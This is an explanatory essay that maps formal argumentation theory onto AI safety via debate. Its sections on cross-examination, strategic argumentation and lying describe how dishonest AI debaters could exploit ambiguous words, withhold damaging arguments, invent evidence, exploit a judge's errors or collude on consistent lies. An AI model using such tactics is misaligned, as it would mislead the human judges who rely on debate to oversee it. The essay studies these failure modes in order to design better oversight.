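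| Element | Persuasion dialogue | 2019 debate game |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A proposition that one side defends and the other doubts | A question with a set of legal answers |
| Fixed background | Context that nobody may dispute | The actual world, which the debaters see and the judge can test once |
| Communication language | Speech acts, each with permitted replies | Any set of messages |
| Protocol | Dialogue so far → legal moves | Question, answers and arguments so far → legal arguments |
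| Turn-taking | Varies by protocol | Strict alternation |
| Effect rules | Each move updates the commitment stores | None |
| Termination | No legal move is left, or the players agree to stop | The dialogue reaches a state the designer has listed as terminal |
| Outcome | Depends on commitments, the status of moves or a third party | Payoffs that depend on the dialogue and the experiment |
| Test of a good design | The result follows from the surviving premises | The result is close to the truth |

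The main gap is in the row for effect rules. The protocol in the 2019 model can depend on everything said so far, so a designer could use it to ban contradictions, but the model doesn't record what each debater is committed to. The paper's detailed results don't need such a record, because the debaters in them only reveal separate true facts, which cannot contradict one another.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to fill the gap. In their example of the dog's ear, the exchange continues until one debater contradicts its answer or an earlier commitment, or says something specific enough for the judge to check with a single pixel. To represent this, they propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Claims would be statements about the network's nodes, and its links would show which claims bear on which. They consider this promising for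 theory but doubt it would be practical, because such networks require a lot of computation and are difficult to obtain.

The last row of the table is an advance on the persuasion literature. Two participants can follow every rule of Prakken's protocol and still agree on something false. Kovařík and Carey include the world in their model, so they can ask how far a result is from the truth, which is what someone supervising an AI system wants to know.

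### Cross-examination

Researchers at OpenAI encountered the problem of commitment while running debates. In the second half of 2019, they looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluator knows little about the subject. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of the team, which also included Irving.

One difficulty was that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words. Suppose it claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the first of these, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice. The opponent could object in advance that "between" is ambiguous,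 but no debater can clear up every ambiguous word in a long argument.

The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets each debater question an earlier version of its opponent and quote the answer in the debate. If the earlier version is asked what "between" includes, it has to answer before it has seen which claim will be attacked, so it cannot choose the meaning that suits its defense. The questioner can then hold the opponent to that definition and show that 5 appears in both lists. A debater that has used the word consistently loses little by answering.

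An ordinary commitment store would not have caught this trick. A debate follows only one line of argument, so the dishonest debater has to explain only one of the two smaller claims. It puts one definition on the record and never states the other, so the store contains no contradiction. Prakken acknowledges a related weakness in his framework. Replies are local to one branch of the dialogue, while commitments apply to the whole of it, and his protocols allow a player to retract a statement in one branch and then defend it in another.

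The nearest older device is the question move in Mackenzie's and in Walton and Krabbe's systems, which makes a participant state a position on something they have not yet mentioned. Prakken left it out of his main protocols, and he lists cross-examination among the limits of his approach. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and the witness says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks whether all students are away in the summer, which would contradict his testimony. The first two questions work only because the witness cannot see their purpose, so a rule that every move must announce its target would make them ineffective.

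The older systems allowed questions, but the person answering could remember the whole conversation and adjust. Questioning an earlier version of a speaker is possible only with software. Barnes and colleagues credit the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Debate researchers could draw less on argumentation research for this rule than for any other they worked out themselves.

Computational argumentation had more to offer on the other rules, including the one that binds a debater to its opening answer. Penalising a debater that contradicts itself is a harsher version of Mackenzie's "resolve", which has the advantage of letting an honest debater correct a slip.

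Another rule deals with claims that are accurate but misleading. It lets debaters step back from the individual claims and argue about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. Some formal systems also let participants argue about whether a move broke the rules. Examples are Arno Lodder's DiaLaw, designed for legal disputes, and protocols developed by Gerhard Brewka. But these arguments concern procedure, and a misleading claim may not break any procedural rule. Kovařík and Carey considered a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, and warned that it might be harder to judge than the original question.

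The rules became more elaborate in the team's later work. Barnes and Christiano thank Joe Collman in *Debate update* (2020) for helping to develop structured debate mechanisms, but the post is mainly about obfuscated arguments, a problem these mechanisms did not solve.

### When debaters write ordinary prose

All the formal rules assume that a computer can tell what each move is. In Prakken's framework, each move has a label for its type, a pointer to its target and a formula for its content, so a computer can check whether the move is legal. AI debaters, however, write ordinary sentences, and a single sentence may contain a concession, a new claim and an attack on two earlier points.

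Kovařík and Carey note that a program can enforce only some rules of debate. It can stop a debater from repeating the same string of words and end the debate after a set number of rounds, but someone has to notice when a debater makes an old point in new words or when neither side has anything relevant left to add. They suggest treating the judge as part of the rules, so that different judges produce different games, since each has their own sense of which arguments are legal and when the debate is over.

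Argumentation researchers ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and made concessions to human reasoning even in systems where every sentence is already a formula. Mackenzie's system recognises only immediate consequences. Someone committed to p, to "if p then q" and to "if q then r" is taken to accept q but not r, because people do not see every implication of what they have said. Walton and Krabbe deliberately used an incomplete set of inference rules, arguing that no complete logic exists for natural language.

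The student witness shows that a judge of free text has to do more than check for logical consistency. The witness can, without contradiction, say that he is a student and that he was at home with the suspect on a day in the summer holiday. The conflict appears only when someone adds that students are away in the summer. The prosecutor has to supply that generalisation, and the judge has to decide whether it is true. (It is plainly not true of all students.) A consistency check on the witness's store would find nothing wrong, however well software translated his sentences into formulas.

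Some of these methods work without a logical language. Working out which moves are in and which are out requires only the pattern of attacks and surrenders. AI debaters could write in plain English and label each statement to show what it replies to and whether it attacks or concedes. A program could then draw the tree of replies and list the points nobody has answered. The judge would still have to decide whether an alleged attack actually counters the statement it replies to, because a debater could label any irrelevant remark as an attack. Questions in cross-examination would need an exemption so that the debater asking them could hide their purpose.

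A commitment store could work similarly, as a list of quotations. A debater that accuses its opponent of contradiction would have to quote the two statements, and the judge would compare those instead of searching the whole transcript. If the opponent replied that the statements use a word in different senses, the accuser could cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent about what it meant.

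## Working out which arguments stand

Once debaters have labelled which statement attacks which, a program can work out which statements survive. The scoring of Paul and Olga's argument about the car did this for one kind of dialogue. Dung (1995) gave a general theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. He wanted to study the basic mechanism people use when they argue and find ways to implement it on computers.

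### Dung's definitions

Formally, a framework is a pair (A, R), where A is the set of arguments and R is the list of attacks. The rest of the theory consists of definitions built on those two things:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
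- A set is complete if it is admissible and includes every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set to which nothing can be added without making it inadmissible.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The holiday debate, with two arguments added, shows how the definitions come apart:

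- E: Expedited service delivers a passport in two weeks.
- P: The passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- B: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- A: Go to Alaska, because a travel forum recommends it and the forum is always right.
- F: Nothing on the travel forum is true, according to a post on the forum.

E attacks P, and P attacks B. A and B attack each other because the traveller can take only one trip. A and F attack each other because they disagree about the forum. F also attacks itself, so it cannot belong to any conflict-free set. The other four arguments form eight conflict-free sets, and five of those are admissible:

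| Conflict-free set | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Yes | It has no members to defend |
| {E} | Yes | Nothing attacks E |
| {P} | No | It has no answer to E |
| {B} | No | It has no answer to P |
| {A} | Yes | A attacks both its attackers, B and F |
| {E, B} | Yes | E answers P, and B answers A |
| {E, A} | Yes | A answers B and F |
| {P, A} | No | It has no answer to E |

The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever they defend, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. Here only E has no attackers. E rules out P, but A still attacks B, so the process stops at {E}. The preferred extensions are {E, B} and {E, A}. Only {E, A} is stable, because {E, B} does not attack F.

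A cautious reasoner who uses the grounded extension therefore believes the claim about the passport service and takes no view on where to go. Someone who uses preferred extensions sees two coherent positions, one for each destination. Under stable semantics, only the Alaska position is accepted, for the bad reason that nothing in the Bali position attacks F, a forum post that refutes itself. Without F, both positions would be stable. If F were the only argument, there would be no stable extension. Scoring debates this way would let a debater change the result by adding nonsense.

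AI debate normally has to produce a winner, so it has no equivalent of the grounded answer, which leaves the destination undecided. Kovařík and Carey list a possible extension of their model that would come close by letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate.

### An argument game for cautious reasoners

It is also possible to find out whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension by playing a game. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, treat such games as proof procedures for Dung's semantics. *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, a survey of the subject, mentions a version that Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published in 1997. The rules are short:

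1. The proponent puts forward the argument in question.
2. The opponent replies with an argument that attacks it.
3. The players alternate, each attacking the argument the other has just used.
4. The proponent may not use the same argument twice. The opponent may.
5. A player who cannot move loses.

In a finite framework, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.

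To prove this, suppose the argument is in the grounded extension, and number each member by the round in which it was added. If an argument attacks a member, some member from an earlier round attacks that argument. The proponent can therefore always reply with a lower-numbered member, which rules out repetition, and eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks. Now suppose the argument is outside the extension. Then it has an attacker that no member of the extension attacks. The opponent plays that attacker, and any reply the proponent finds is also outside the extension, so the opponent can do the same again. The proponent cannot repeat arguments, so eventually runs out of them.

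In the example, the proponent of B can answer P with E. The opponent does better by playing A. The proponent has already used B, so the only available reply is F. The opponent then plays A again, and the proponent has no reply left.

The outcome can depend on which player is banned from repeating arguments. If the ban applies to the opponent instead, and the proponent's arguments must all be compatible with one another, the game tests whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. The proponent of B now wins by answering A with B a second time and answering P with E, even though there is no new information about Bali. The ban works like a burden of proof because it determines who loses when an exchange becomes circular.

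A loss in the grounded game also doesn't show whether an argument is defeated or undecided. The proponent of P loses because E refutes P, and the proponent of B loses because the dispute with A has no resolution. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, separates these cases by reversing the roles. The first player, the Skeptic, tries to show that an argument is defeated, and the second, the Optimist, tries to show that it is accepted. If neither has a winning strategy, the game is a draw and the argument is undecided. In the example, the Skeptic wins on P, and B is a draw.

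A winning strategy has to answer every attack the opponent might make, but a record of one dispute shows replies to only some of them. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics* presents a different game, in which a single win for the proponent proves that an argument is in the grounded extension. This game also needs far fewer moves. AI debate usually gives the judge the first kind of record, which leaves out the replies to some possible attacks.

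Once the framework is written down, software can check who has a winning strategy. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) translates debates into a standard model of systems with several agents. It expresses the winning conditions in strategy logic, a formal language for stating what players can bring about, and compares the method's speed with that of specialised argumentation software.

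### The same calculation in AI debate

Getting from here to AI debate takes only one simplifying assumption, that the objections form a finite tree. The answer is at the top, objections to it are on the next level, objections to those objections are on the level below, and so on. Irving and colleagues drew trees of possible debates in the post that announced their proposal.

Dung's rule for such a tree is the one that scored Paul and Olga's moves: a claim is accepted if every attacker is rejected, and rejected otherwise. Write v(x) = 1 if claim x is accepted and v(x) = 0 if it is rejected. Then

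v(x) = 1 − (the largest v(y) among the attackers y of x),

where the largest value is 0 if x has no attackers.

The tree also describes a game in which one debater states x, the other picks an attacker y, and they continue until one of them cannot reply. Let w(x) = 1 if the debater who stated x wins with best play from there, and 0 otherwise. The opponent will pick the attacker with the largest w(y), so w(x) is 1 minus that value, which is the same equation as before. Both quantities equal 1 at the tips of the tree, so they agree one level up, and so on up to the answer. Game theorists call this procedure backward induction, and a perfect player would use it to evaluate a chess position.

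The choice of semantics also makes no difference in a finite tree. Dung showed that if a framework has no infinite chain of attacks, its grounded, preferred and stable extensions are the same set. A finite tree has no such chain, so all three semantics accept the same claims and reject the rest.

The same point may come up under several objections, so the tree may contain several copies of it. The copies don't affect the result, because a claim's status depends only on the status of its attackers. *When Are Two Arguments the Same?* defines, for frameworks in general, when two arguments are equivalent under the grounded extension. It also gives a second definition, based on what each player can achieve in the argument game.

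In Dung's theory, an argument that nobody attacks is accepted by default, but a judge in an AI debate may still reject the final claim as false. This rejection can be modelled as one more attack, to which no reply is allowed, so the judge's decision sets the value at the tip. In their 2018 complexity analysis, Irving and colleagues assumed that judges are limited but make no errors, and that debaters have unlimited computing power.

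In one version of the holiday debate, the traveller is the judge. Bob argues for Bali (B). Alice can object that the passport will not arrive in time (P) or that it will rain all week (R). Bob can answer P with the two-week expedited service (E) and R with the fact that July is in the dry season (M). Alice can reply to E that the flight leaves in ten days (T). The traveller accepts M and can check T against the ticket.

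| Claim | Attackers | Ticket confirms ten days | Ticket says six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: the flight leaves in ten days | None | Accepted | Rejected |
| E: expedited service takes two weeks | T | Rejected | Accepted |
| P: the passport will be late | E | Accepted | Rejected |
| M: July is in the dry season | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| R: it will rain all week | M | Rejected | Rejected |
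| B: go to Bali | P, R | Rejected | Accepted |

If the flight leaves in ten days, Alice's best objection is P. Bob replies with E, Alice replies with T, and the traveller checks the date on the ticket and rules for Alice. The traveller has read four claims and heard nothing about the weather. If the flight leaves in six weeks, all of Alice's objections fail and Bob wins.

The debate gives the same result as the calculation only when the debaters choose well. If Alice opens with the argument about rain when the flight is ten days away, she loses, and the traveller sets off for Bali without a passport.

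A mistake by the judge can also reverse the result. Misreading the ticket changes the verdict on Bali, because it changes whether each claim between T and B stands. If the flight leaves in ten days, a mistake about M would make no difference, because the passport objection already defeats Bali. If the flight leaves in six weeks, the same mistake would make the correct answer lose.

Skilled debaters make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose an opponent can raise any one of ten false objections to a correct answer, and each objection has a single true reply, which the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the time, independently of the others. An opponent who picks an objection at random wins 5% of the time, but one who knows which replies the judge will reject wins whenever there is at least one, which happens about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The backward induction is still exact, but the debaters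 are now exploiting the judge's errors.

### Two reasons for setting the frameworks aside

Kovařík and Carey set Dung's frameworks aside because the literature on them focuses on reasoning that allows claims to be retracted, and takes the language of the debate and the structure of the arguments as given.

The objection about retraction confuses a speaker withdrawing a statement with a reasoner withdrawing a conclusion after hearing more. Dung's theory is about the reasoner. When a new argument arrives, the old ones stay in the framework and only their status may change. Prakken's protocols, which Kovařík and Carey preferred, do have an explicit move for retracting a statement.

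Judges in an AI debate have to change their minds in this way too, including in Kovařík and Carey's model. To show how a dishonest debater can stall, they construct a question that contains an improbable problem and an equally improbable fix. At first neither affects the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls to 0, although the true answer is 1. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix and bring the estimate back up. The case for Bali, the passport objection and the expedited service follow the same pattern. In another of their examples, each new fact swings the judge from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other.

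The objection makes more sense if it is about the debaters in that model, who only reveal true facts about the world, because a true fact never needs retracting. But that is a poor reason for leaving Dung's work out of AI debate beyond this one simple model. His interests were also wider than the objection suggests. The full title of his 1995 paper ends with "n-person games", and he showed that certain solutions of cooperative games correspond to stable extensions.

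The complaint about structure is much stronger. In an abstract framework, the attacks between arguments are part of the input. A program can calculate that P defeats B once it is given that P attacks B, but it can't determine from the content of the arguments whether P attacks B. In an AI debate, the debaters often dispute whether one statement counts against another.

### Looking inside the arguments

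Structured argumentation goes some way towards meeting that complaint. Systems of this kind build arguments out of facts and rules, and then work out the attacks. In assumption-based argumentation, which Dung helped to develop in the 1990s, the designer supplies four things:

- a formal language;
- a set of inference rules;
- a set of assumptions, which are statements that hold unless somebody argues against them;
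- a contrary for each assumption, meaning a statement that conflicts with it.

An argument is a tree of rule applications that leads from assumptions and facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

The first three arguments about Bali could come out of rules like these:

1. If Bali is warm and the traveller can get there, go to Bali. "The traveller can get there" is an assumption, and its contrary is "the passport will be late".
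2. If the traveller uses the ordinary service, the passport will be late. "The traveller uses the ordinary service" is an assumption, and its contrary is "expedited service is available".
3. Expedited service is available. This is a fact.

A program can now find the attacks on its own. The passport argument attacks the case for Bali because its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption in rule 1. The fact about expedited service attacks the passport argument in the same way. These arguments and attacks form a Dung framework, which the program evaluates as before.

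ASPIC+, the other leading system, distinguishes strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which can have them. An argument can attack another argument's premise, a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule, or the use of that rule. The last kind of attack is Pollock's undercutting defeater, as in the example of the red lamp shining on the wall. The designer can rank rules and premises so that an attack fails if the argument behind it is too weak. Dung's semantics then applies to the attacks that succeed.

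ASPIC+ can also represent support, which abstract frameworks leave out. When a debater gives evidence for an earlier premise, one option is to treat the evidence as a separate argument with a support link to the original. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* finds disadvantages in using this approach with ASPIC+ to evaluate debates, and recommends joining the two arguments into one compound argument. An attack on the evidence then also attacks the larger argument that depends on it, as a judge in an AI debate would want.

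Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which arguments are independent pieces of evidence rather than attacks on one another, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), is the starting belief plus the strength of every piece of evidence revealed. Suppose the odds that a car is reliable start at 1 to 1. Three reviews each double the odds, and a mechanic's report divides them by four, so the final odds are 2 to 1 in favour. A framework in which the report is stronger than each review and defeats them one by one would reject the car. Dung's model also applies the same rule to every argument, whereas lawyers distinguish between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

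Structured systems therefore address only part of the complaint, because they construct the arguments but still have to be given the language and the rules. Somebody has to write down that a late passport prevents a trip to Bali and that using the ordinary service makes the passport late. This is feasible for a dispute about a statute or a small database. But a debate about a novel piece of AI research would require formalising the subject the judge does not understand, and the people or systems doing it could make mistakes or cheat.

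### Acceptable and true

Structured argumentation also lacks the underlying model of the world that Kovařík and Carey wanted. If the knowledge base still lists an expedited service that closed last month, every system described here will accept the argument that relies on that service.

It is still possible to say when the accepted claims would be the true ones. Suppose the judge's verdicts at the tips of a finite tree are all correct, and every claim higher up satisfies two conditions:

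- If the claim is true, none of its attackers is true.
- If the claim is false, at least one of its attackers is true.

Backward induction then accepts exactly the true claims. The proof again works upwards from the tips. If backward induction is right about all of a claim's attackers, it accepts the claim exactly when none of them is true. By the two conditions, this is exactly when the claim is true.

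Neither condition comes from Dung's theory. The condition on false claims requires the tree to contain a true objection, so a false claim can stand if that objection is missing. The condition on true claims is easy to break, even with true statements. For example, "Bali is expensive" may be true and relevant even if Bali is the best choice. If Alice labels this statement an attack and Bob has no reply, the calculation rejects Bali. The scheme therefore works only if "attack" means a refutation and the judge rejects the label for anything weaker.

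### A formal model of moral debate

*Alignment Gaps* counts a model of moral debate as a formalisation of AI debate. This is probably the model in *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory*, a poster that Jackson, Luck and Black presented at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They extend Dung's frameworks with the philosopher John Broome's concept of a reason, which he defines by its role in explaining what somebody ought to do. They also define a game that involves human moral judgements, and demonstrate the formalism on trolley problems, where someone must decide, for example, whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

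Jackson and colleagues say the main difficulty is the lack of universal criteria for assessing moral reasoning, and this is a difficulty for the tree calculation too. Suppose one side argues for diverting the trolley, the other objects that this would kill somebody who was safe, and the first replies that killing one person to save five is permissible. The traveller could settle the holiday debate by looking at a ticket, but the final claim here is a moral judgement. Two judges who disagree about it will reach opposite verdicts on the trolley, and backward induction gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

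Irving and colleagues had asked for experiments on the related question of whether debate leads to good behaviour when the question is moral and the judge is biased. They thought researchers could test this without waiting for AI systems capable of general dialogue, and that debate might apply to questions of fairness and bias. The poster presents a formal model of moral debate but does not test whether debate overcomes a judge's bias, so calling it a formalisation of the 2018 proposal overstates the link between them.

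Moral reasons also tend to weigh against one another, which brings back the problem of evidence that accumulates. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues formalise an ethical theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker by giving reasons weights and comparing arguments as if in a tournament. They work out when different definitions of a permissible action agree. The weights are inputs to the calculation, so people who weigh a promise and a life differently can still reach different conclusions from the same arguments.

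## Hiding, inventing and choosing arguments to win

The methods in the previous section start from a complete list of arguments, but in a real dispute the list contains only what the parties chose to say. Strategic argumentation is the study of which arguments a self-interested agent reveals, withholds or invents. It matters for AI debate because training rewards debaters only for winning.

### Gaining by silence

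*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied mechanism design to the problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as auction rules, under which self-interested people still produce a good collective result. In the model, each agent privately holds some of the arguments in a Dung framework. Each agent announces a set of arguments at the same time as the others, and a program pools the announcements and computes the grounded extension. The aim is to accept the same arguments as a judge who knew everything the agents know. The mechanism is strategy-proof if revealing everything is at least as good for each agent as any alternative, whatever the others do.

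Three arguments are enough to show how this can fail. Bob wants the traveller to choose Bali, and Alice wants Alaska.

- B (held by Bob): Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- P (also held by Bob): The passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- A (held by Alice): Go to Alaska, because nowhere warmer is on offer.

P attacks B, and B attacks A. Alice knows nothing about the passport and reveals A.

| Bob reveals | Accepted arguments | Destination |
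|---|---|---|
| B and P | P and A | Alaska |
| B only | B | Bali |
| P only | P and A | Alaska |
| Nothing | A | Alaska |

Bob gets his way only by keeping quiet about the passport. He has said nothing false, and the program has made no mistake with the arguments it received.

Here the hidden argument attacks Bob's own case directly. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives an example in which the conflict is harder to see, because it arises only through other people's arguments. Part of the previous section's holiday debate has the same structure. Suppose Bob holds B and also T (the flight leaves in ten days), a travel agent holds E (expedited service takes two weeks), and this time Alice holds P. T attacks E, E attacks P, and P attacks B. If everyone speaks, T defeats E, so P stands and Bali loses. If Bob withholds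 T, E defeats P and Bali wins.

Rahwan and Larson considered this kind of dishonesty almost impossible to detect in practice. Their example is a witness who withholds evidence against a defendant because it would also damage the witness's own character.

### When revealing everything is best

One argument indirectly defeats another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. A direct attack counts, since it is a chain of one. In the travel agent's version, T indirectly defeats B through a chain of three attacks.

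Rahwan and colleagues assume that each agent has a focal argument and cares only about getting it accepted. They prove that if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument, every agent's best strategy is to reveal all its arguments. The proof relies on the fact that adding an argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only if the new argument directly or indirectly defeats it. If none of Bob's arguments defeats his focal argument B, directly or indirectly, each further argument he reveals either helps B or makes no difference to it.

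The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Bob also had an unanswerable reply to P, he could reveal T and still win. The paper also gives an exact condition: an agent whose focal argument fails under full disclosure could not have saved it by withholding something, whatever the others reveal. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to apply.

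The 2008 paper assumes instead that agents want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, like politicians who lose face whenever one of their points fails. Full disclosure is then best if no agent has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. Rahwan and Larson also claim the converse, that every strategy-proof mechanism of this kind meets the condition, but that claim is too strong. Their proof relies on a single example with five arguments, in which an agent gives up one argument to save two others. The three-argument example is a counterexample. Bob's argument P attacks his own argument B, but if he only counts his accepted arguments, he gets one whether he hides P or reveals it, so he has no reason to hide it.

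Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, took the same question to preferred semantics.

The idea of a focal argument fits an AI debater's goal well, since all that counts is whether its answer wins. But the condition on what agents know is far from met, because two copies of one model know roughly the same arguments, so each knows the objections to its own answer.

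Fortunately, strategy-proofness is a stronger condition than AI debate needs. It requires full disclosure to be best against every opponent, even one who never raises an obvious objection, whereas a debate only needs to end well when the opponent is trying to win. If both debaters have the same arguments and each has room to state all of them, either one can bring every argument into the debate, whatever the other withholds. The debater who would win under full disclosure can therefore always win. If Alice had known about the passport, Bob would have gained nothing by staying silent.

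Kovařík and Carey use this reasoning to prove that their simple debates, in which debaters reveal one fact per turn, reach the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are facts the answer depends on. With fewer turns, the guarantee no longer holds, which is one reason the length of a debate matters.

The assumption of shared knowledge can also fail. Kovařík and Carey list imperfect information as an extension of their model and consider it especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone would enjoy. Debaters that search the web or run experiments separately could find different evidence. If only one of them finds the damaging document, that debater is in Bob's position.

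### Holding back a winning argument

*Argumentation and Game Theory* (Rahwan and Larson, 2009) describes another reason to stay silent. Alice wants to go to the ballet and Brian wants to watch soccer, but both would rather go to either event together than stay at home. Each has an irrefutable argument against the other's plan. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, and Brian can say that his ex-wife, whom Alice cannot stand, will be at the ballet. If both use these arguments, they stay at home, so each has a reason to stay silent if the other is going to speak.

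If Alice and Brian take turns, make one argument at a time, and cannot rejoin once they pass, the order of speaking decides the outcome. If Alice goes first, she should begin by saying that she is sick, before anybody has mentioned soccer. This rules out soccer, so Brian would only hurt himself by bringing up his ex-wife, and they go to the ballet. If Brian goes first, he can use the same tactic to get his soccer match.

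This problem does not arise in AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because the game is zero-sum. No outcome is bad for both sides, so a debater has no reason to withhold a decisive objection. But a developer could accidentally recreate the problem by penalising both debaters whenever a debate is inconclusive. Each might then leave a weak answer unchallenged to avoid a stalemate.

Order can still matter in a zero-sum debate, but the advantage may go to the second speaker instead. In Kovařík and Carey's simple debates, the second speaker always does at least as well as the first because it can respond to what the first has revealed.

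In 2001 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein looked for debate rules that give a listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when two debaters can present only some of the relevant considerations. Rahwan and Larson note that the setting is very restricted, with five possible arguments, no explicit relations between them and two outcomes. Glazer and Rubinstein's work is still closer in aim to AI debate than most work on persuasion dialogue is, because they judge a rule by how often the listener gets the answer right.

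### Inventing arguments

The results on hiding assume that agents cannot invent arguments. In the 2008 model, an external verifier can check whether an agent has the argument it presents, and any agent caught inventing one is removed from the game. Rahwan and Larson compare this to perjury, which at the very least discredits everything else the witness has said. They note that Glazer and Rubinstein make the same assumption.

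Rahwan and colleagues later dropped the verifier. Full disclosure without lies is then the best strategy if two conditions hold for every agent:

- None of the agent's own arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument.
- No argument that the agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend its focal argument.

The first condition removes the motive for hiding arguments, and the second removes the motive for inventing them. The second cannot realistically be met in ordinary-language debates, because almost any objection has some possible reply that would defeat it if the reply were true. For example, if Alice says the passport will be late, Bob can invent an express service. The condition holds only in an artificial framework with a short, fixed list of possible arguments.

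Martin Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009) distinguishes two types of dishonesty. Lying is asserting something one believes to be false, while bullshit, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is asserting something without believing either it or its opposite. Chiaki Sakama's *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) studies formal debates in which players may use arguments they do not believe.

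A language model that invents a reference because it sounds plausible may have no belief about whether the reference exists. A method that detects lies by comparing a debater's statements with its beliefs would then find no contradiction. An opponent could still refute the statement by showing that the reference does not exist.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

In AI debate, the opponent takes over the verifier's job. Kovařík and Carey leave lies about individual facts out of their analysis because a lie loses if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test it and penalise the liar. This reasoning is convincing when the disputed fact is the colour of a pixel, but most claims in a debate about scientific research can't be checked with a single quick test. For those claims, the proposal depends on the 2018 paper's claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

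An opponent first needs an incentive to refute the lie, and the zero-sum reward provides one. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it directly, so the debaters might both earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies.

Irving and colleagues accept that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. They propose using the same network weights for both debaters, which makes the debaters equally capable but doesn't make their tasks equally difficult. A lie may take a minute to construct but a week to expose, so an honest debater with only a few minutes could fail to expose it despite being as capable as the liar.

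Debaters with the same weights can still have different information during a debate, because each one's reasoning is private. Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater its opponent's activations, meaning the internal numerical state of the network, from earlier turns. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Refuting a lie is harder because a debater that detects it in its opponent's activations still has to convince a judge who cannot read them.

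A debater that expects to lose has a further reason to lie. If only winning counts, a lie could win it the debate and can't make its loss any worse. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large and risky fight. They suggest that judges award scores between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, so that a failed gamble makes the loss worse. Human judges would then have to make finer judgements, when they may already struggle to pick a winner.

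Another variant uses a different agent for each step of the debate. The agent making Alice's seventh statement would have no incentive to defend a lie or mistake in her second. But the judge would have to decide who won each exchange separately, which Irving and colleagues think may be much harder than judging a complete debate.

### Choosing a move

A debater that hides and invents nothing still has to choose which arguments to make. In *A Game-Theoretic Measure of Argument Strength for Abstract Argumentation* (2008), Paul-Amaury Matt and Francesca Toni used a zero-sum game to measure an argument's strength. A proponent picks a set of arguments that includes the one being measured, and an opponent picks a set to use against the proponent's. Both choose at the same time and may choose at random.

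The proponent scores 0 if its own set contains a conflict, and 1 if the set is free of conflict and the opponent fails to attack it. Otherwise, if the proponent's set makes a attacks on the opponent's and receives b attacks from it, the proponent's score is

½ × (1 + a/(a + 1) − b/(b + 1)).

The argument's strength is the average score the proponent can guarantee. If P attacks B and nothing attacks P, the strength of B is 1/4. If E attacks P, the proponent can play B and E together, and the strength of B rises to 1/2. An unattacked argument has strength 1. Grounded semantics would fully accept both the unattacked argument and the defended one, but this measure penalizes the defended one for being controversial.

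Matt and Toni's game is zero-sum and both players know all the arguments, as in the intended form of AI debate, but its payoffs are different. An AI debater gets nothing for making many attacks if the judge rejects them all, and a single successful refutation is meant to be decisive. Rewarding debaters by Matt and Toni's formula would encourage them to raise many objections.

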